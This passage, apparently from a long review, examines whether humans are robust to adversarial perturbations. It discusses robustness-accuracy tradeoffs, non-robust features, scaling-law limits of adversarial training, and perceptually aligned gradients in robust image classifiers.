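| Pictures | Root-mean-square change, 64 × 64 pixels | Root-mean-square change, 400 × 400 pixels | ℓ2 norm, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 norm, 400 × 400 |
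|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 2.6% | 0.7% | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 1.8% | 0.8% | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The total ℓ2 norm rose in all three cases, so a fixed ℓ2 budget would have become less effective at higher resolution. But the norm rose by much less than the factor of about six needed for the networks to keep the same resistance per value.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the images or the networks are responsible. A construction based on the argument Shafahi and colleagues used for enlarged digits suggests it is the networks. A system for large pictures could average neighbouring pixels to shrink each picture to 64 by 64, then use the robust network for small pictures. Averaging can't increase the root-mean-square size of a perturbation, so the combined system would be about as robust per value as the smaller network. It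 would lose fine detail and probably some accuracy, but the images themselves don't prevent it from being robust.

### Could evolution and development find a robust solution?

A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed, according to Daniely, that robust learning can require much more data than ordinary learning. Mahloujifar and colleagues report that Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues proved that, if a robust classifier exists, a small number of examples contains enough information to find it. The two results are compatible, because the number of examples can be small compared with the number of possible images and still be far more than ordinary learning needs.

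Extracting that information may take too much computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, presents a theorem that some problems can be learned efficiently in the ordinary sense and have a robust solution, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find that solution. Such an algorithm learns from averages over the data rather than from individual examples. The theorem doesn't show that recognising objects is one of these problems.

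The two-sphere experiments show that the amount of training data can matter. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simple network on about 50 million points, and it reached a perfect solution with no adversarial examples. The same kind of network, trained on only a million points, made no errors on 20 million test points but still had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a direct way to build a robust classifier for the two spheres, although standard networks are extremely hard to train robustly on them in high dimensions.

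At three fixations a second for 12 hours a day, a child has about 47 million glimpses a year. The similarity to Gilmer's 50 million points means little, because successive glimpses are alike, few come with labels, and recognising objects is a different problem from telling spheres apart. Evolution has had vastly more time to shape vision, but it can do so only through the genes that guide the brain's development.

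It's also unclear why natural selection would favour this kind of robustness. Our ancestors never encountered perturbations designed with gradients, so resistance to them would have to be a by-product of coping with things like fog, dim light and camouflage. Good average performance doesn't guarantee such a by-product. Gilmer and colleagues started one network from a perfect solution and kept training it to reduce its average loss. The loss fell, but within 1,000 steps the network had developed adversarial examples. Natural selection likewise responds largely to how well a visual system works on average, across many situations and lives.

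Nobody has shown what robust learning requires for natural vision, let alone that evolution and development met those requirements. If people are robust, some combination of the two must have met them, but whether people are robust is still in dispute.

### Which inputs and distances should a theorem about people use?

All these theorems need a space of possible inputs and a way to measure distance in it. A network's inputs are pixel values, but a person's could be the pixels on a screen, the light reaching the retina, or the responses of the light-sensitive cells in both eyes over time. The choice affects the result because peak density depends on how we describe the input. Blur makes neighbouring cells respond alike, so natural scenes fill only a tiny part of the space of conceivable responses. A theorem like the one for the cube would therefore again guarantee very little.

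Whether adversarial examples are inevitable also depends on how we choose to measure distance, which is partly why Shafahi and colleagues call the question ill-posed. For people, the random variation in the eye's own signals is a more natural unit than pixel values, since the brain can't reliably detect a change much smaller than that.

Measured in this unit, a theorem about network defences guarantees people a little robustness. The theorem covers randomized smoothing, the method of repeatedly adding noise that Shah and Raj used to certify R-Blur. As Pal and colleagues state it, if the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has probability p, no change with an ℓ2 norm below

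σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can replace that answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The result holds whatever the classifier does with the noisy copies. It would therefore hold for a brain if the noise in the light-sensitive cells were independent, followed a bell curve and had the same size for every picture. For a viewer who answers "bananas" 99.9% of the time, the protected norm would be about 3.1σ.

That protection covers only tiny shifts in each cell when the change is spread over many cells. If a picture covers a million cells, a norm of 3.1σ allows an average shift of only about 0.3% of the noise in each. The theorem doesn't establish whether a change beyond that limit could alter what the person sees.

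## Does human vision refute a tradeoff between robustness and accuracy?

A classifier that resists small perturbations may have to make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Networks with adversarial training do make more such mistakes than networks without it, and researchers disagree about why. Today's training methods may be poor, or robustness and accuracy may conflict so that no classifier can fully achieve both. Human vision is a weaker counterexample to such a conflict than it seems. People recognise objects accurately and ignore tiny perturbations, but "accurately" usually means in agreement with labels that other people wrote.

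### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that robustness and accuracy conflict in a simple invented task. A classifier has to predict whether a label y is +1 or −1 from two kinds of features. One reliable feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η × y and standard deviation 1.

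Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 1/√10,000, or 0.01, but leaves the mean at 0.03 in the right direction. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. That is enough to move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, but far too little to turn the reliable feature from 1 into −1.

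| Classifier | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Uses only the reliable feature | 95% | 95% |

A cleverer classifier can't get the best of both. The theorem states that if a classifier's accuracy without an attack is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under an attack of size 2η or more is at most

[ p / (1 − p) ] × δ

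With p at 0.95, the fraction is 19, so a classifier that is 96% accurate on unattacked examples can be at most 76% accurate under attack. If it is 99% accurate on unattacked examples, that limit drops to 19%.

The proof relies on a disguise. When an attacker reverses the weak features but leaves the reliable one right, the result looks exactly like an unattacked example of the opposite label whose reliable feature happens to be wrong. To classify those unusual unattacked examples correctly, a classifier has to trust the weak features, and it then gets the attacked examples wrong. Let e₁ be its error rate on unattacked examples whose reliable feature is right, and e₂ its error rate on those whose reliable feature is wrong. Then

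error without an attack = p × e₁ + (1 − p) × e₂

accuracy under attack = p × e₂ + (1 − p) × e₁

If the first line is at most δ and p is at least one half, the second line can't exceed the theorem's limit.

More training data doesn't help, because the theorem also covers a classifier that knows exactly how the examples arise. But the result depends on the reliable feature being imperfect. If p is 1, the theorem sets no limit, and that feature alone gives perfect accuracy with or without an attack. So for real pictures, the question is whether the features that survive an attack are enough to determine the label.

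Real networks show a tradeoff somewhat like the one in the invented task. When Tsipras and colleagues raised the budget used in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 from zero to 8/255, accuracy on clean pictures fell from 92.2% to 79.6%, while accuracy under attack at 8/255 rose from zero to 41.9%. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. The paper suggests that telling similar classes apart, such as breeds of dog, requires sensitivity to small differences, and an attacker can exploit that sensitivity.

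### Do networks use patterns that people ignore?

The invented task is only relevant if pictures contain something like its weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this by training networks on pictures with labels that look wrong to people:

1. They took a training picture, such as a dog, and chose another class as the target, such as "cat".
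2. They made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network classified the dog as a cat.
3. They labelled the altered picture "cat" and added it to a new training set.
4. They trained a new network on that set alone, and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

In one version they chose each picture's target label at random. In another, they gave every picture from a class the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". The second version is the harder test, because a network that learned to recognise the visible dogs would call real dogs cats.

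| Labels in the training set | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on unaltered large photographs (nine classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target for each picture | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Same wrong label for a whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the adversarial changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats and help to identify them, even though people don't see a cat. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. They also suggest that these features are a reason attacks transfer, since networks trained separately on similar pictures are likely to pick up the same patterns.

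This shows that the patterns are predictive, but a tradeoff also requires them to contain information that robust features lack. If an animal's shape is enough to identify it as a cat, a faint texture that also indicates "cat" is redundant, and ignoring it doesn't reduce accuracy. In the invented task, the weak features correct the 5% of cases in which the reliable one is wrong. The relabelling experiment doesn't measure how often weak features make such corrections in photographs. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a case in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists.

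It is also unclear what the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether they are real aspects of the world that people cannot perceive, or artifacts. If a pattern came from the camera or the file format, for example, a person looking at an actual cat would lose nothing by missing it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes Ilyas and colleagues' interpretation by examining the same features in networks trained in different ways.

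### Does human accuracy count as evidence?

The argument from human vision is that people classify pictures accurately and resist small perturbations, so accuracy and robustness can go together. A network's failure to combine them must then come from the network or its training. Tsipras and colleagues note that this is a common assumption in the field.

Whether people are robust is still in dispute. The claim that they are accurate has a separate problem, because people supplied or checked the labels in image datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and when a label records what people see, people are accurate by construction.

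Suppose that, in the invented task, a person can perceive only the reliable feature, and a researcher asks that person to label all the examples. The labels will always match the reliable feature. Measured against those labels, p is 1, the person is 100% accurate, and there is no tradeoff. But the person is wrong about the real y in 5% of cases, and a classifier that used the weak features could have corrected nearly all of those mistakes. High human accuracy on human labels therefore can't show that robustness doesn't reduce accuracy, because the labels may leave out whatever people can't see.

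The refutation is still useful if the goal is to build a network that labels photographs as people do. Human judgment is then the right standard, and the features people use are sufficient by definition. A tradeoff that appears only when the label is something people can't see doesn't hinder that goal, but it matters in tasks where the correct answer doesn't depend on the viewer, such as deciding whether a mole is cancerous.

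Tsipras and colleagues suggest that people might give up accuracy by ignoring patterns that networks exploit. Networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people are insensitive to. But there are more ordinary explanations for the networks' advantage. Few people have studied the dozens of dog breeds in ImageNet, and a network can also learn the labelers' habits.

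A better test would use labels that don't depend on anyone's perception, such as the species of a moth or the result of a biopsy. Researchers could train people, an ordinary network and a robust network on the same pictures, then remove the fine patterns from the test pictures. If the ordinary network had outperformed both the people and the robust network, and its lead then vanished, people's robustness would be lowering their accuracy. The people would need to be trained well. In the moth experiment of Talbot and colleagues, volunteers improved considerably when a robust network exaggerated the right features, so some of their original shortfall came from overlooking robust features.

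### How far apart are real classes?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) give a different reply to Tsipras and colleagues, without using evidence from people. They measured how far apart pictures of different classes are in four datasets by finding, for every training picture, the nearest picture with a different label under the ℓ∞ norm.

| Pictures | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes |
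|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| Photographed house numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Large photographs in nine classes | 0.005 | 0.180 |

In every dataset, the smallest distance between training images of different classes is at least three times the largest change an attack is usually allowed to make. Test images are about as far from training images of other classes. These figures exclude a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

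Yang and colleagues then proved that if all pictures of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and resists every change of size up to r. It gives each picture the label of the nearest natural picture. A natural picture of a cat is at distance zero from the class of cats and at least 2r from every other class. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from the class of cats and more than r from the others, so its label stays the same. With the CIFAR-10 distance, r would be 0.106, or about 27/255, more than three times the usual limit on the size of an attack. They concluded that the tradeoff is not intrinsic to image classification, and argued that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't apply to images because its two classes overlap, while real image classes don't.

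The proof requires all possible pictures of different classes to be separated, but the measurements cover only the pictures in a collection. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but the gap is more serious than they suggest, because samples from the invented task would look well separated too. With 50,000 examples of 10,000 weak features each, even the two closest examples with different labels would typically differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, about 70 times the attack's size of 0.06. This is because in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two examples differ widely in at least one feature, whatever their labels. Yet the theorem shows that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new examples from this task.

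The Livermore study raises a different difficulty. Roughly 280 of its attacked CIFAR-10 pictures misled most of the human viewers, though the attack changed no pixel value by more than 8/255, or 0.031. Apparently no photograph of another class lies that close to the originals, but some pictures that people would assign to another class do. The classifier in the proof would keep the original label for all of these pictures, so it would count as perfectly robust even though people would say it was wrong.

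The training experiments of Yang and colleagues are better evidence that the tradeoff comes partly from current methods. On CIFAR-10, a network with adversarial training classified about 93% of its training pictures correctly under attack, but only 44% of new ones. It was both accurate and robust on the training pictures, but this did not generalise. Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random units during training. On the house numbers, this improved one robust training method from 91.9% to 94.1% on clean pictures and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. The network trained without dropout could not have been at the limit of a tradeoff, because both measures improved.

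### What robust networks achieve now

Most studies of robust networks don't report how accurate an ordinary network would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides that comparison for 186 networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every network with the same suite of attacks, AutoAttack. The table gives the most robust network in each category.

| Pictures and attack budget | Best ordinary network, clean | Most robust network, clean | Most robust network, under attack |
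|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

All four robust networks use *MeanSparse* (2024), a method applied after adversarial training. It blocks small variations around the typical value of each internal feature, which leaves fewer variations for an attacker to exploit. The newest networks on RobustBench date from 2024, so the table may miss later progress. Reznik and Sipper list the adversarially trained network Swin-L at 79.7% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures and 62.3% under attack at 4/255. Their sample of 1,000 pictures gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the difference from the 62.1% in the table is within sampling error.

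The first two columns overstate how much accuracy robust networks lose, because the best ordinary networks often have a different design and some were trained on far more images. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A few robust networks outperformed their ordinary counterparts, but by less than half a point, and those counterparts were trained with older recipes.

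The loss in accuracy is real, but it has been shrinking. Robust ImageNet networks published in 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, while those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%. A true tradeoff would limit only the best possible classifiers, and networks still improving in both accuracy and robustness haven't reached that limit.

Other evidence also suggests that networks have room to improve. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) used a network's gradient to alter random noise until the network classified it as, say, a cat with more than 90% confidence. By one measure, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas real CIFAR-10 photographs of a class varied in only about ten. Across 18 networks, the images varied in fewer directions for networks with higher robust accuracy, but even for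 the most robust, they varied in far more directions than the photographs did. A network could become less confident about such noise without misclassifying any real cats, so accuracy doesn't seem to require this fault.

Salvatore and colleagues overstate the contrast by treating the photographs as a stand-in for human perception. People would also see a cat in a cat photograph with faint speckle added, and speckle can vary in every direction. Nobody has measured the full range of images that people would confidently call cats.

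### Can more computing power close the gap?

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues at Livermore estimated how far adversarial training could go with unlimited resources. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million adjustable parameters on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a formula to the results:

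L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

L measures the combined error on clean and attacked pictures, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E, the error that remains however large N and D become. A further adjustment accounts for how realistic the generated pictures are.

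The formula helped them choose an efficient combination of network size and training data, which they used to reach 73.71% accuracy under attack. It also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with perfectly realistic training pictures. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time. Their best network used a little over 10²¹ operations. The prediction extrapolates far beyond the data and assumes that the training method stays the same, so it describes the limits of that method and not of robust vision in general.

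To find out where the missing 10% might come from, they ran the labelling test described earlier. Their best network had got 2,629 of 10,000 attacked pictures wrong, and three team members and GPT-4 labelled those pictures. The three people then labelled the clean versions too.

The three people were right on about 64% of the attacked pictures, and GPT-4 was right on 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would have made no mistakes on the 7,371 pictures that the network got right. On that assumption, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. They concluded that the ceiling exists largely because the attack changes some pictures so much that they no longer match their labels. When they removed the 727 pictures they had judged invalid, the network's accuracy rose to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

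The close match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling is probably partly a coincidence. The same people mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions of those 2,629 pictures. Those errors alone would lower human accuracy over the whole test set by about 3 percentage points, so the attack explains only part of the human shortfall. The human figure is also not a fixed limit. If a future network relied on more of the features that people use, attacks on it would probably mislead people more often and lower the human score.

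### Why 90% is not a person's robust accuracy

The network scored 74% against a white-box attack, designed with its own gradients, while people scored 90% on images designed to fool the network. The two figures therefore don't show that people are more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues say in a footnote that their figures don't represent how people would do if they were attacked themselves.

For each picture, AutoAttack looked for a change within the budget that would make the network fail. A different change within the same budget might have misled a person but not the network, so the attack's failure on 7,371 pictures is no evidence that people would resist an attack on them. A white-box attacker, with full knowledge of a person's visual system, could use the images from this study whenever they worked and look for better ones whenever they didn't. If the assumption about the 7,371 pictures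 is right, the study therefore gives an upper limit of 90.46% for these viewers' average accuracy under a white-box attack, but no lower limit.

A fairer comparison would show the same attacked pictures to a second robust network that played no part in designing them. It too would probably do better on them than on attacks designed with its own gradients. If people still did better than that network, they would be better at resisting these particular transferred attacks. But the theorem compares accuracy on clean examples with accuracy under the worst change an attacker could make, so this result would not show that people combine high accuracy with high robustness in the theorem's sense.

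## What do human-recognizable perturbations say about robust networks?

The wormhole images misled people because robust networks guided their design. Changes designed in the same way with an ordinary network had almost no effect. The difference comes from robust networks' perceptually aligned gradients, which point towards features that people associate with the target class. Nobody trains these networks to generate images or to identify which changes people would recognise. Adversarial training may therefore make a network's vision more like human vision in general, or it may produce little more than this one resemblance.

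### What happens when we follow the gradient

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used projected gradient descent with much larger budgets than usual. To generate pictures of a chosen class, they took 60 steps within a total ℓ2 budget of 40. Each step had an ℓ2 norm of 1, a root-mean-square change of about 0.26% of the pixel range.

In an ordinary network, the first step or two usually change the classification, because thousands of tiny changes add up, but the picture still looks the same. Further steps add more of the same fine pattern. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) shows that even at a norm of 40, the result looks like a grainy version of the original. In a robust network, scattered faint changes hardly affect the score, so the gradient points towards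 changes that form larger structures. Each step strengthens these structures, and at a norm of 40 the picture resembles the target class.

Tsipras and colleagues had already noticed that robust networks' gradients looked more meaningful to people. They suggested that adversarial training causes this by teaching a network to ignore small changes that people also ignore. Santurkar and colleagues then used robust classifiers to turn horses into zebras, fill in missing parts of photographs and make rough sketches look realistic.

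Santurkar and colleagues generated pictures that scored 259 on one standard measure of image quality, ahead of the leading image generator, BigGAN, at 233. But that measure relies on another network's confidence, and they point out that the score could be inflated because their pictures are in effect adversarial examples. On a second measure, where lower is better, their pictures scored 36.0 and BigGAN's scored 7.4. Gaziv and colleagues asked people directly, so their experiments are better evidence that people recognise the changes.

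A network's gradient can be recognisable to humans and still show that the network relies on the wrong features. One robust network, trained to tell horses from zebras, apparently associated horses with blue sky, so following its gradient from "zebra" to "horse" didn't turn the zebra into a convincing horse.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues took two unrelated photographs and altered the first until the layer just before a network's final scores gave nearly the same output for both. The altered picture still looked like the first photograph when the network was an ordinary one, but came to look like the second when the network was robust, even if the second showed a kind of object absent from the training pictures. Matching the robust network's outputs also took a change far larger than any allowed in adversarial training,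 so that training had affected how the network responds to much more than slightly altered training pictures.

### Does the effect require adversarial training?

Kaur and colleagues found the same effect in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages a network's scores over many noisy copies of the input. They had trained the underlying network on pictures with random noise, without any attacks. Following the gradient scattered bits of the target object around the picture when there was little noise, but tended to draw a single object when there was more.

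Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the converse in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* They trained networks to have recognisable gradients, without showing them attacked images, and then measured their robustness. The training minimised

classification error + λ × sum over classes of [ 1 − cos(network's gradient, reference gradient) ]

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, and λ sets the weight given to their agreement. Nobody knows the ideal reference gradient, so the researchers tried several substitutes. The simplest pointed from the training picture towards an arbitrary picture of the target class. The most sophisticated came from a diffusion model, a type of image generator that gradually turns noise into a picture.

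| Training method (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 0.5 | Under attack, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients towards one picture per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training at ℓ2 0.5 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |

Increasing λ made the gradients more recognisable and the network more robust. At an ℓ2 budget of 1, twice that used in adversarial training, the network trained with the diffusion model's gradients outperformed the adversarially trained one, 30.4% to 18.8%.

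The second row of the table concerns the direction from a dog photograph to one arbitrary cat photograph, which poorly describes what people look for in a cat. Gaziv and colleagues found that moving a picture in such a direction, by blending in a photograph of the target, didn't change what people reported at any budget they tried. Yet training a network's gradients to point that way gave it most of the robustness to ℓ2 attacks that adversarial training gives. The benefit may therefore come from pointing the gradient towards natural pictures of any kind, rather than from matching human perception.

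### Why robust gradients look like something

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation along these lines. Natural images are concentrated in a small part of the space of all possible images, so we can picture them as lying on a thin, curved sheet, or manifold. A small move along the sheet leads to another natural-looking image, while a move off it adds something that natural images don't contain, such as fine grain.

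At any picture, we can split a network's gradient g into a part along the sheet and a part at right angles to it, g_off. If we add faint random noise with standard deviation σ to every value, the score changes by an average squared amount of σ²‖g‖². The part of the noise that points off the sheet contributes σ²‖g_off‖², so

share of the response due to off-sheet noise = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

The right-hand side is also the share of the gradient that points off the sheet. So if a network ignores off-sheet noise, its gradient must point towards other natural-looking pictures.

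Adversarial training discourages sensitivity in every direction, but a network needs some sensitivity along the sheet to tell cats from dogs. It can lose its off-sheet sensitivity without misclassifying any natural picture, so training removes that sensitivity first. Suppose the part of the gradient along the sheet has length 1 and the off-sheet part has length 5. The smallest attack that raises the score by one unit then has a norm of about 0.2 and is 96% off-sheet, measured by squared norm. If training cuts the off-sheet part to 0.2, the same rise takes a norm of about 1, and 96% of the attack lies along the sheet. The smallest attack is now five times larger and recognisable to people.

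Srinivas and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with increasingly strong robustness penalties. Off-sheet sensitivity fell first, while sensitivity along the sheet stayed about the same. Stronger penalties then reduced sensitivity along the sheet too, and accuracy dropped sharply. The networks' gradients looked most like a diffusion model's when the penalty was of intermediate strength. This may be why the guide Gaziv and colleagues trained at a budget of 10 was less efficient than the one they trained at 3.

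The evidence has two gaps. Srinivas and colleagues measured resemblance with a program based on AlexNet instead of asking people, and they did not rigorously prove that robust training must reduce off-sheet sensitivity first.

### What if human gradients are like this?

If nearly all of a person's gradient lies along the manifold of natural images, the most efficient way to make that person answer "cat" is to draw parts of a cat. An attacker who starts with a dog would produce a dog with slightly feline ears, then something in between, then a cat. A few well-placed cat features might still mislead someone who glances at the picture but not someone who studies it. With larger changes, however, deceiving the viewer would differ only in degree from changing the picture's subject.

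Ganz and colleagues suggest that human vision works this way. People can describe which features of a picture would have to change for it to show something else, and Ganz and colleagues argue that changes unrelated to those features don't affect people. This argument has a gap, because someone who knows what makes a cat look like a cat could also be sensitive to patterns they can't describe.

The wormhole images don't rule out human sensitivity to unrecognisable perturbations either. They were made using only changes found in a robust guide network's gradient, so they would look recognisable even if people had that sensitivity. Ordinary networks' perturbations do look like noise, and their failure to affect people shows that people don't share those networks' off-sheet weaknesses, though people could have other off-sheet weaknesses.

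Suppose the unrecognisable part of a person's gradient were three times as long as the recognisable part. A guide that captured the recognisable part perfectly would then have a C of only 1/√(1 + 3²), or 0.32, with the whole gradient. For small changes, an ideal attacker would need about a third of the guide's norm for the same effect, and most of the resulting perturbation would be unrecognisable. Nobody has measured the ratio of the two parts in people.

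### How varied are the images that count as a cat?

Salvatore and colleagues made images from random noise that networks confidently accepted as a cat or another class. They used two measures to estimate in how many directions these images varied. The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

where λ₁ to λ_D are the variances along D independent directions. It equals D if the images vary equally in every direction, and 1 if they vary in only one. The other measure compares each image's distance from its nearest neighbour with its distance from the second nearest. In a space with many dimensions, these distances tend to be nearly equal.

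| Images of one CIFAR-10 class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

Their main illustration compares the 3,060 with the 20, but these figures come from different measures. Using the participation ratio for both gives a larger contrast, and using the nearest-neighbour estimate for both gives a smaller one. Both measures fell as robust accuracy rose across the networks they tested. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528 for "a photo of a bedroom", and about the same for a string of random letters.

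Salvatore and colleagues argue that this variety causes adversarial examples. A set of images that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every picture, so a small change can turn any picture of a dog into one the network accepts as a cat. In their simplified model, the average squared distance from a random image to such a set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. The squared distance between two random images is typically 512.

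Their samples also show a limit to perceptually aligned gradients. Even a network with 43% robust accuracy turned noise into images that still looked like noise. Only the most robust networks produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and only for the classes whose images varied least. Santurkar and colleagues had instead started from rough, blurred patterns in the target class's typical colours, which already contained some information about the class.

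The comparison with people is weaker, because photographs stand in for everything that people would accept as a cat, including photographs with faint speckle. We can calculate how much the speckle matters for the participation ratio. If the speckle's variance is *a* times the average variance of the photographs' pixel values, a ratio of 10 becomes

(1 + a)² / [ 1/10 + (2a + a²)/3,072 ]

| Speckle's standard deviation, relative to that of the photographs | Participation ratio |
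|---|---|
| No speckle | 10 |
| One-tenth | 10.2 |
| Equal | 40 |
| Twice | 232 |
| 17 times | about 3,060 |

The objection from faint speckle therefore fails, because this measure gives little weight to directions with little variation, and faint speckle makes almost no difference to it. Speckle twice as strong as the variation in the photographs would bring the ratio close to that of the most robust networks, but people would probably struggle to recognise anything in a picture 32 pixels wide with that much noise.

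It is a stronger objection to counting a set's dimensions. If people accept every sufficiently slight variation of one cat photograph, the set of images they accept has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense. The same is true of every network here, robust or not, because its confidence changes gradually as the image changes. The nearest-neighbour estimates are lower because they depend on a limited number of samples and on how the researchers found those samples.

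A more serious problem is that the network images, unlike the photographs, started as noise. A small change is enough to make an ordinary network classify noise as a cat, so its samples remain almost as varied as the noise. A robust network requires a larger change, which makes its samples more alike. The participation ratio therefore largely measures how much the noise must change to be classified this way. Its link with robust accuracy is still informative, because robust accuracy is measured by attacking photographs.

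A fair test of people would also start from noise. When Gaziv and colleagues did this, people chose the target animal 70% of the time after a change with a norm of 30. If the noise covered the full pixel range, the change's squared norm was only about 7% of the noise's, so the images were still mostly noise. People had to choose one of nine animals, just as the CIFAR-10 networks had to divide their confidence among ten classes with no option for "none of these". Under similar rules, people might accept far more varied images than the tests with photographs suggest, though probably with much less confidence than the networks.

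### Where robust networks and people disagree

Adversarial training makes networks more like people in some ways that nobody trained for. As a video plays, a network's internal response traces a path from frame to frame. In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) measured how sharply such paths bend by averaging the angle between successive changes. In human perception, the path is straighter than in the raw pixels. Most adversarially trained classifiers also straightened it, while ordinary ones usually made it more crooked. Networks built to cope with blur and other ordinary damage didn't straighten the path in the same way, so this likeness doesn't come with every kind of robustness.

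Robust networks and people still often disagree about what an image shows. Reznik and Sipper used BigGAN to make 1,008 images on which two robust networks confidently gave different answers, such as "lion" and "race car". Their gradient-free search varied the generator's inputs and kept the images that divided the networks most. Sixty people, ten per image, then chose between the two answers for a sample of the images, with no time limit.

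On images built to make two networks disagree, the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority answer of the other participants matched an individual's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The networks' average had to be 50%, because every human answer agreed with one of the two competing networks and contradicted the other. But a single network could have scored much higher. In a simulation, a network that shared people's category boundaries scored about 86% on such images, which lowered its rivals' scores. None of the four real networks stood out in this way, and even when all ten people agreed, their scores ranged only from 45% to 55%.

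This test was hard on the networks, because the search targeted each network's own peculiarities and nobody could do the same for a person. The networks did better on images built against other networks, matching 65% to 72% of human choices. Reznik and Sipper also tested 17 robust networks that had not been used to make the images. On average, these agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Even this comparison may favour people somewhat, since the 17 networks were trained on the same kind of data as the four attacked networks and could share some of their weaknesses.

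Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy didn't agree more closely with people. But all of them were near the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, so comparing them reveals little about how robust networks differ from ordinary ones. In earlier work that Reznik and Sipper cite, Golan and colleagues made images that ordinary and robust networks classified differently, and people's judgments tended to match those of the robust networks.

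Model metamers reveal another kind of disagreement. *MAME*, a study of how to find metamers, defines them as inputs that differ physically but that a given system processes as equivalent. The pairs of photographs that Engstrom and colleagues matched inside an ordinary network are nearly metamers for that network, though people see two different things. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) found more generally that artificial and biological networks ignore different things. According to Reznik and Sipper's summary, when people couldn't recognise one network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network.

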